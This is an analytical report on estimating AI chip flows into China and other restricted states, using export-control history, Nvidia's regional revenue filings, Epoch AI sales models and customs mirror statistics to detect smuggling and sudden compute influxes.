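# Detecting a Sudden Compute Influx to a Restricted State from Trade Data, Filings and Model Releases

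## What counts as a compute influx, and how chips reach a restricted state

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Some chips still arrive, with or without permission, and nobody publishes a full count of either kind. Research groups, journalists and congressional staff estimate the number from indirect evidence such as chip sellers' accounts, customs tables, indictments, satellite pictures and the models that Chinese companies release. They would most like to detect a *compute influx*, a rise in the AI chips a state can use that is large and fast compared with its existing stock and the pace at which it was adding chips.

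Legally, the restricted states are Macau and the countries in the Commerce Department's Country Group D:5, which include Afghanistan, Belarus, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nearly all the published evidence concerns China, presumably because no other country on the list has an AI industry that buys hundreds of thousands of chips.

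An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Such calculations are most of the work in both training, when a developer adjusts a model on data, and inference, when the finished model answers users. Chips from the American company Nvidia made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public counts of AI hardware. Buyers usually get chips already installed in servers, which typically hold eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A training cluster connects many servers on one fast network so that thousands of chips can work on a single model.

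Analysts track compute, the amount of arithmetic that chips can do, because so much of AI progress has depended on it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. Chips are also easier to track than other inputs, such as training methods, which leave no purchase records. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and almost all of the leading ones are made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan.

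### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a head count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100 of 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. AI can work with less precise numbers, and halving the digits roughly doubles the speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses each chip's highest rated speed at 8 bits or more. By this measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, and its newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

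The rating has to be the "dense" one. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" figure, which is twice as high and applies when the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The two are easy to confuse. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists the B200's dense 8-bit performance as roughly 10 petaFLOPs (10 thousand trillion operations a second). That looks like the sparse figure, and using it would make a B200 count as about five H100s instead of two and a half.

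A more serious problem with the unit is that it measures only arithmetic speed. The standard example is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American limits. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. But it also has very fast memory, which is often what matters in inference, because a model writes its answer one small piece at a time and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. The H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025, equal to 195,000 H100e. If the 20% advantage held for all inference, those chips could serve as many users as 1.56 million H100s, eight times the number that the H100e figure implies. IFP points out that developers now also use inference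 while building models, to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores.

For Huawei's chips, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Huawei publishes no 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is twice the 16-bit rating. It is also unclear whether the chips reach their theoretical speed in practice.

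Epoch AI now publishes a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Estimated growth depends heavily on the measure used. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The index is calculated from specifications, so it can overstate real performance. A Russian news report on it, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput in a test with a real model. Nearly everyone still reports compute in H100e, which is a decent unit for training. Claims about serving capacity in H100e are more doubtful, especially where H20s make up much of the total.

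### Four routes

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* breaks the compute at a country's disposal into four terms:

usable compute = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + remote access

Legal imports are foreign chips that China bought while the rules allowed it, or under licence. Smuggled chips entered China in breach of the controls. Domestic production is mostly Huawei's Ascend line, with some chips from smaller makers. Remote access means that a Chinese customer uses chips in another country, often Malaysia, over a network. ChinaTalk's estimate for China totals about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Part of any such estimate is guesswork about smuggling and rental.

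Most of the uncertainty in that range comes from smuggling and rental, because sellers' accounts and company reports cover the other two terms fairly well.

Real cases can fall under more than one of these terms. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses, while Nvidia's inspection found servers equivalent to some 86,000 at its sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they are smuggled chips. Whatever Megaspeed rents to Chinese companies out of the 86,000 is remote access. An analyst who adds up press reports without separating the two will count some chips twice. The term "domestic" also needs qualifying, because Huawei obtained more than two million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) from TSMC through shell companies, according to IFP.

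Remote access is the disputed part of the sum. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, citing network delay. That seems a weak reason, because a training run happens inside the foreign data centre and only instructions, data and results have to travel. Chinese limits on sending data abroad may be the bigger obstacle. In November 2026, after Washington moved against such rentals, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. This is some evidence that losing rented compute can delay a model, in which case the sum should include it.

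### Stock, flow and cluster

The *stock* is the compute a country has at a given date, the *flow* is the compute it adds in a quarter or a year, and a *usable cluster* is the compute one developer can use for one model. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a smuggling broker reportedly sold 2,400 chips to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The sale adds to China's stock but gives the country's leading AI laboratories no additional compute.

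A country may have far more chips than it is using. Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated that China's known workloads need at least 558,000 H100e. To get from there to a total of 2.8 million, he assumed that only about 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. Public lists of clusters tend to undercount. Federal Reserve staff (2026) caution that the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

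Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that quality matters less than this suggests, because AI work runs in parallel and China can combine four or ten times as many weaker chips. ChinaTalk replied that China makes fewer chips as well as worse ones, so a Chinese company would have to concentrate the national supply more than any American laboratory does, while its rivals compete for the same chips. Huang is right that more chips can make up for slower ones up to a point, but ChinaTalk's reply is still a good reason not to use a national total to measure what the best laboratory can train.

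A *sudden influx* is a departure from trend in the flow:

excess = chips added in a period − chips expected from the earlier trend

The trend itself is steep, so normal growth can easily raise a false alarm. Suppose a state added 100,000 H100e last quarter and held a million at the end of it. If its additions grow as fast as the world's, about 2.5 times a year by Epoch AI's figures, it should add roughly 126,000, 158,000, 199,000 and 250,000 over the next four quarters. Adding 250,000 in the last of those quarters would therefore be on trend, even though it is 2.5 times what the state added last quarter. Adding 500,000 in that quarter would exceed the trend by 250,000, about 17% of the 1.48 million the state would hold when the quarter began. Most people would call that an influx, though there is no agreed threshold.

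ChinaTalk's range for the Chinese stock is three million wide, so an excess of 250,000 would not show up in it. Analysts do better to track the flow through a single route, or to compare two stock estimates made with the same method, because their errors partly cancel.

### Which chips China could buy, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips, including the A100, that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links between chips. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October 2023 and in force from 16 November according to the National Law Review (2023), ended those sales, and Nvidia designed the H20.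 In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. It reversed course in July (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which made it possible to license the far more powerful H200.

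The purchase figures below are ChinaTalk's, largely from Epoch AI's data.

| Nvidia chip | Main period of legal sale to China | H100e per chip | Chips bought | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 0.32 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2023, to October | 1.0 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
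| H200 | from January 2026, under licence | 1.0 | no settled count | no settled count |

Different chip models could be legally sold to China at different times, so a chip's model often indicates how it got there. An H800 in a Chinese data centre was probably bought lawfully in 2023, whereas a B200 is not a lawful purchase, because the US government never approved the sale of Blackwell chips to China.

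Two more changes came in November 2026. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two days later, a rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence when they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies from restricted states with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The regulator calculates this measure by multiplying speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

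### From order to release

A chip bought openly passes through seven stages before it shows up as a better model, and each leaves a different kind of record.

| Stage | Typical record |
|---|---|
| Order | press reports, tenders, suppliers' forecasts |
| Licence | confidential BIS files, occasional disclosures to Congress |
| Shipment | the seller's quarterly accounts, freight papers |
| Customs entry | trade statistics by HS code, the international number for a class of goods |
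| Installation | satellite images, power contracts, company announcements |
| Training | developers' technical reports, where they choose to publish them |
| Release | the model itself, its test scores and prices |

A record that chips reached one stage, such as an order or a licence, is poor evidence that they reached the next. IFP estimated that China already had roughly a million H20s when the order for 1.3 million more was pending. ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million H20s sold to China in total, so much of that order cannot have arrived. A licence does not show that chips arrived either. BIS approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, according to House committee records in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that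 around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Even after chips clear customs, operators may not switch them on for a while, and You and colleagues warn that their sales figures may include such chips.

The other routes leave different traces. Rented chips appear in the host country's import statistics, not China's. Huawei's chips don't cross a border as finished goods, so analysts have to work from production estimates and from buildings, as Epoch AI did with a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Smuggled chips have no licence, and their customs papers may be false or inconsistent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggled chips also show up in resellers' offers and in court cases. The largest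 case so far, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, concerns $2.5 billion of hardware. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

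## Reading Nvidia's revenue by region

Nvidia's accounts are the fullest public record of AI chips as they leave the seller. Because its shares trade in the United States, Nvidia files a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) and an annual report (Form 10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and both contain a table of revenue by region with a line for China. That line does not measure the value of the chips that went to China, and in late 2025 Nvidia changed the rule for what goes into it.

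### Which country a sale belongs to

One sale can involve four different countries: the country Nvidia sends the invoice to, the country where the customer has its headquarters, the country the goods are shipped to, and the end user's country. Three hypothetical sales show how these can differ.

| Invented sale | Invoice | Headquarters | Shipment | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company buys AI chips through its Singapore office for a data centre in Texas | Singapore | United States | United States | United States |
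| A Chinese maker of graphics cards buys gaming chips through its Singapore office for a factory in Vietnam | Singapore | China | Vietnam | anywhere |
| A Taiwanese server maker sells to a broker, who smuggles the servers into China | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan | China |

Only the last of these is diversion, and it would not appear under China whether Nvidia sorted its revenue by invoice or by headquarters.

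Through the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to regions by where it invoiced the customer. Since the following quarter, it has used the location of the customer's headquarters. The company believes this gives a better picture of where its revenue comes from, according to *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. Nvidia also restated the two previous years, so figures for fiscal 2025 are available under both methods. The invoice figures below come from Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*.

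| Fiscal 2025, $ billion | By invoice | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore and all others | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |

China's figure rose by 46% although Nvidia sold no additional chips. Companies headquartered in China must have received at least $7.9 billion of invoices outside the country that year, but the table doesn't show where the goods went.

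Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China fell 21%, from $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which is consistent with the loss of most of its H20 business in April 2025. Comparing the old report with the new one gives a false increase of 15%, because the old report's figure of $17.1 billion for fiscal 2025 was not based on customer headquarters.

Even on a consistent basis, Nvidia's China revenue figure includes a lot besides AI chips in China. In the quarter to 26 April 2026 it was $4.55 billion, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Yet Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips (the H100, H200 and H20) to China that quarter, and it had no permission to sell the newer Blackwell chips there. Gaming cards presumably account for part of the revenue but hardly all of it, because $4.55 billion equals 71% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything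 outside data centres. Nvidia publishes no breakdown, but some of the rest is probably networking equipment, or goods that Chinese-owned companies received in other countries.

A year earlier, the China line was $9.66 billion, including $4.6 billion of Hopper chips. Without them it would have been $5.1 billion, close to the 2026 figure. Based on these two quarters, the line has a base of around $5 billion that has little to do with licensed AI chips, so new licensed sales would appear as a rise above that base. An increase of about $2 billion would be noticeable. Diverted chips wouldn't appear in the China line because Nvidia books them under some other customer's country.

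### The Singapore invoices

While Nvidia still reported revenue by invoice location, Singapore attracted the most suspicion of smuggling. It accounted for $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, or 18.1% of revenue, but less than 2% by shipments. At least 16% of revenue, about $21 billion, therefore came from goods invoiced through Singapore and shipped elsewhere. That was more than Nvidia's entire China revenue for the year by invoice, which helps explain the suspicion. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Singapore's share was 22% in the quarter to July 2025, or $10.1 billion of $46.7 billion.

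A much better explanation is the ordinary one Nvidia gives, that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Its filing for the July 2025 quarter says that 99% of the "controlled data center compute revenue" invoiced to Singapore came from customers based in the United States. The restatement fits this explanation, since reported US revenue rose by $16.2 billion when Nvidia sorted revenue by customers' headquarters. The other 1% was at most $101 million that quarter, enough for roughly 3,000 Blackwell chips at $35,000 each.

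But a customer "based in the United States" may be a server maker such as Supermicro. The chips in the $2.5 billion of servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted would count as American revenue in Nvidia's table. The gap between 18% and 2% is therefore very weak evidence of diversion, and the 99% figure is equally weak evidence against it.

Outsiders can no longer track Nvidia's Singapore revenue, because Nvidia now counts customers headquartered there under "other". That category totaled $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

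### How server makers hide the final buyer

Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through another company. Direct customers include server manufacturers, distributors, firms that assemble complete systems, and some cloud companies. Three unnamed direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. When a manufacturer builds Nvidia's chips into a server and sells it, the buyer's contract is with the manufacturer. Nvidia says it estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, so even Nvidia doesn't have a complete record of who ends up with its chips.

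A server maker may in turn sell to a cloud company, which then rents the chips to an AI developer. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue that quarter by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

Customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of them presumably contract manufacturers of servers, bought $42.3 billion of Nvidia products in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part went to end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, worth up to $10.2 billion, went to buyers in Taiwan, Japan, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and everywhere else, including any whose servers were moved on to China. That remainder could include diversion on four times the scale of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

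Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 processors unaccounted for, would be hard to spot for the same reason. According to Epoch AI, it bought from both Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. Its direct purchases would now fall under "other", while those through Aivres would count towards the country where Aivres has its headquarters.

### From dollars to chips

To compare revenue with other evidence, an analyst has to turn dollars into a number of chips:

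chips of one model = compute revenue × share of that revenue from the model ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia publishes the first input, comments on the second and rarely discloses the third. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch fills the gaps in its model of worldwide chip sales.

Epoch AI starts with data-centre revenue and subtracts networking, meaning the cables and switches that connect chips. In fiscal 2025 that left $102.2 billion of compute revenue out of $115.2 billion. Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It then divides each quarter's compute revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when presenting results. For example, Nvidia disclosed that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. Prices come from press reports, analysts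 and occasional remarks by Jensen Huang. Epoch AI uses price ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in the large GB200 systems that most buyers choose.

Nvidia sells some of its chips in complete servers, so dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip overstates the number of chips sold. One estimate put the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above the price of its chips alone, so the count would be about 38% too high if Nvidia sold only complete servers. Epoch AI thinks the real effect is much smaller because other companies assemble most of the servers. A 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own servers made up 20% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for the effect instead of modelling it.

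In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October, which let outsiders check Epoch AI's model. (He said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is a good result for a method that relies heavily on reported prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that typically span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and ranks the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable of any chip designer's.

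A 15% error is too large for detecting smuggled chips, though. The missing 460,000 Blackwells equal about 1.15 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e for all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia's total isn't known precisely enough to find smuggled chips by subtracting legitimate purchases from it. The model also counts a diverted B200 the same way as any other B200 sale.

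The model also blurs sudden changes. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end almost a month after the calendar ones, so Epoch AI converts sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. For example, Nvidia learned on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and its fiscal quarter ended on 27 April. Spreading that quarter's $4.6 billion of H20 sales evenly assigns about $1.4 billion to April, although Nvidia could sell the chip freely only in the first days of that month.

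In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia replaced the table that split data-centre revenue into compute and networking with one that splits it by type of customer. Unless Nvidia gives the older split elsewhere, analysts will have to estimate the first input as well. Networking's share of data-centre revenue varies too much to treat as a constant. It was 18% in fiscal 2024, 11% in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

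### The H20 as a worked example

The method works much better for chips that Nvidia designed for China. Almost every H20 went to a Chinese buyer, so an estimate of H20 sales is also an estimate of what China received.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20s to China between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed only $4.6 billion of this, for the quarter to April 2025. The rest seems to be inferred from Epoch AI's estimate that the H20 made up about 13% of compute revenue from February 2024 onwards. Applied to fiscal 2025's $102.2 billion, that share gives $13.3 billion, which brings the total to $17.9 billion.

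Epoch AI's middle price per chip is about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025. $13.3 billion buys 1.09 million chips at the 2024 price, and $4.6 billion buys another 0.40 million at the 2025 price, for a total of about 1.49 million chips at an average of $12,000. At 0.15 H100e per chip, China received about 224,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's nearly identical count is not independent confirmation, because it relies largely on Epoch AI's data. A better check comes from analysts quoted by Reuters in February 2025, who estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, again roughly $12,000 each.

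Reported prices for 2024 run from $10,000 to $15,000. The 13% share is uncertain too. If the true share in fiscal 2025 was 11% or 15%, total sales were about $16 billion or $20 billion, respectively. The table shows the resulting H100e.

| Average price | $16 billion of sales | $18 billion | $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 240,000 | 270,000 | 300,000 |
| $12,000 | 200,000 | 225,000 | 250,000 |
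| $15,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |

The H20 count is very solid by the standards of this subject. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost two, but both errors would have to go in the same direction to reach either one. The gap between them, 140,000 H100e, is only about 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

Using the wrong regional table would cause a larger error than misjudging the price. The 13% matches China's share of fiscal 2025 revenue by customer billing location. By customer headquarters, China's share was 19%. Using 19% in the same calculation would give $24 billion of sales and about 2 million H20s. That estimate would be too high because the larger share includes purchases of other products and deliveries to other countries.

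The method will be less useful for the H200. Nvidia sells it all over the world, so a count of H200s doesn't show how many went to China, and Epoch AI doesn't separate them from H100s. An estimate of licensed H200 sales depends on Nvidia choosing to report its Hopper revenue from China, as it did in the April 2026 filing.

### Write-downs, commitments and forecasts

Other parts of the accounts show chips that did not reach China. When a company can no longer sell what it has made or ordered, it records the loss as a charge. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that the new licence requirement would cost it up to $5.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase obligations, and in May it booked a charge of $4.5 billion. It also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, or about 220,000 chips.

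A charge of this kind reflects what Nvidia had paid or owed to its suppliers, which is much less than the chips would have sold for. If making an H20 cost between a quarter and a half of its $12,000 price, then $4.5 billion would cover parts for 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The reported Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s falls within that range, but the estimate is far too rough to confirm it.

Nvidia can still sell chips it has written off, and the buyer may be outside China. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to the earnings-call transcript from AlphaStreet. Fortune (2025) reported a $180 million benefit from such sales, which is compatible with the $650 million figure if the benefit is the part of the write-down that Nvidia reversed. At $12,000 a chip, $650 million is about 54,000 H20s. An analyst who assumed that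 every H20 went to China would have wrongly counted those chips there.

Nvidia's purchase commitments, the amounts it has promised to pay suppliers, are a much weaker signal. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to long-term memory contracts. It does not break the commitments down by the end customer's country, and a Chinese order would be too small to notice in the total. Even 600,000 H200s would sell for only about $15 billion, and would cost Nvidia considerably less to make.

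Nvidia's revenue forecasts also call for caution, because the company can leave China out of a forecast and still sell there. In August 2025 it excluded the H20 from its outlook, while its finance chief, Colette Kress, said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if politics allowed. It earned only about $50 million under H20 licences that quarter, according to Game Industry Library (2025), or enough for some 4,000 chips. In its August 2026 outlook, Nvidia (2026) again assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, but it then made $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. It kept the same assumption in its November outlook, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), which is easier to believe this time because Nvidia has said that it stopped those shipments.

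## Reading customs statistics and transshipment hubs

Customs records are more useful for finding diverted chips than Nvidia's accounts, which mostly show who paid for the chips. Customs offices record what crossed a border, its value and the other country involved. Most countries publish monthly totals by type of good and partner country. These totals are free and prompt, but the categories are very broad, and smugglers fill in some of the underlying declarations.

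### What the codes cover

The first six digits of a Harmonized System (HS) code mean the same thing in nearly every country. Countries can add further digits, but those finer categories are hard to compare across borders. AI hardware can fall under at least three six-digit codes, depending on how complete the product is when it crosses the border.

| HS code | Official scope, roughly | AI hardware under it | Other goods under it |
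|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | processing units of computers | complete AI servers | ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
| 8473.30 | parts and accessories of computers | accelerator cards and boards | gaming cards, motherboards, cases |
| 8542.31 | processors and controllers | packaged chips not yet on a board | chips for phones, cars and appliances |

None of the three customs codes isolates AI accelerators, and 8542.31 is the least useful. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023, according to *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* from OEC, a website that compiles trade data. That was 15% less than in 2022, even though sales of AI chips surged. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20s to China over more than a year. Even if all of them had crossed a border under this code, they would have made up only 6% of one year's world imports.

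Analysts therefore rely mainly on the two computer codes, or on the four-digit heading 8471, which covers products from laptops to AI servers. Adding the codes together can count the same accelerator more than once, because it may leave one country as a chip, the next as part of a board and a third inside a server.

### Unit values, weights and routes

Customs tables usually give a weight or a number of items along with the value. Dividing the value by either gives a unit value, which helps to tell AI servers from cheaper computers. Three recent cases give an idea of what an AI server is worth on paper. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) and Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describe two batches that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in 2026. Outlook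 India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports the third, which comes from an American indictment.

| Batch | Servers | Total value | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized in June 2026 | 72 | $13 million | $181,000 |
| Shipped to Kuala Lumpur, then to a buyer in China, according to the indictment | 27 | $7.6 million | $281,000 |
| Seized in October 2026 | 30 | $12.2 million | $407,000 |

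At the prices Epoch AI uses for 2024, eight H100s cost $200,000 to $256,000, and a complete server costs perhaps 38% more, or $276,000 to $353,000. The indictment's figure is consistent with such a server. The October figure is about right for eight of the newer B200s. The June figure looks too low for either, so those servers may have held fewer or older chips, or customs may have valued them differently. Unit values can distinguish AI servers from laptops and most ordinary servers, but they don't reliably show which chip a server contains.

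Where a table gives quantities only by weight, the analyst has to guess what else was in the shipments. Suppose an AI server costs $280,000 and weighs 130 kilograms, or about $2,150 per kilogram, and the other computers on the route are worth $500 per kilogram. If a month's trade averages $1,000 per kilogram, AI servers make up about 65% of its value. But if the other computers are worth $800 per kilogram, the AI servers' share is only about 32%. Some of the high-value shipments that the American nonprofit C4ADS examined had no recorded weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

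A jump in Taiwan's computer exports is more likely to consist of AI servers than a jump in China's, because Taiwanese manufacturers build many AI servers in Taiwan but make most of their laptops in China. International databases often put Taiwan into a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), according to the World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site. Analysts therefore have to take the figures from Taiwan's own trade office.

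Commercial databases of individual shipments are much more specific, because some declarations name the product. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used such records to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. These records are good evidence that a route exists, but they cover too little of the trade to show how much hardware moves through it.

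### The gap between Malaysia's records and China's

When goods go from one country to another, both countries' customs offices record them. Comparing the two records is known as mirror statistics. The most important result so far from this method comes from *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published in September 2026. It reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

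The simple difference is $3.2 billion. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually don't, so the Malaysian figure needs a small increase before the comparison:

unexplained imports = China's recorded imports − Malaysia's recorded exports × (1 + freight and insurance rate)

A rate of 10%, which is generous for goods as expensive as AI servers, gives $3.8 billion − $0.66 billion = $3.14 billion. The estimate of more than $3 billion of smuggled chips follows if all the unexplained imports were servers containing restricted chips.

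Smugglers have reason to declare servers to Chinese customs. American export controls are not Chinese law, and a Chinese importer with proper papers can resell the servers openly and pay the foreign supplier through a bank. The exporter has more reason to lie, because American officials watch Malaysia closely. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. We would therefore expect export-control evasion to produce high recorded imports in China and low recorded exports from Malaysia, whereas import-tariff evasion tends to produce the opposite pattern.

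Dividing the $3.2 billion gap by the unit values above gives a rough number of chips. At $281,000 per eight-chip server, the gap equals about 11,400 servers with 91,000 chips, or 91,000 H100e if the chips are H100s or H200s. At $407,000 per server, it equals about 63,000 chips, or about 157,000 H100e if they are B200s. If the whole gap is smuggling, the Malaysian route would account for roughly 14 to 24% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling through 2025.

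### Innocent explanations

Differences in timing are the easiest explanation to dismiss. A server that leaves Malaysia in December may reach China in January, but air freight takes days and the comparison covers two years. Even if the Chinese figures included an extra month of trade, that would explain only about $160 million of the gap.

Honest differences in valuation can't explain much of the gap either. A middleman may buy a server at one price and invoice the Chinese buyer at a higher one, but prices would have to rise more than sixfold on the way to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.

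The rules for naming the partner country are a bigger problem. China, like most countries, normally lists imports by *country of origin*, where the goods were made or last substantially changed, while exporting countries list the last destination they know of. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. China's recorded imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China, even though everyone has filled in the forms correctly.

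Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research company, reports that the server maker Wiwynn began mass production at a plant in Johor, near Singapore, in 2023. Super Micro added capacity there for up to 5,000 server racks a month and began shipping from it in late 2024. Many of the servers that China recorded as Malaysian could have come from plants like these.

They could even have been AI servers that China was allowed to buy. Nvidia could sell the H20 to Chinese customers until April 2025, so for more than half of the two-year period a Malaysian factory could lawfully have built H20 servers for China and shipped them through Hong Kong. At about $130,000 per server, $3.2 billion would have bought about 24,000 of them, containing 193,000 chips, or about 13% of all the H20s Nvidia sold. That share is possible, but Chinese companies also assemble servers at home, and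 it seems unlikely that Malaysian plants had that much of the business.

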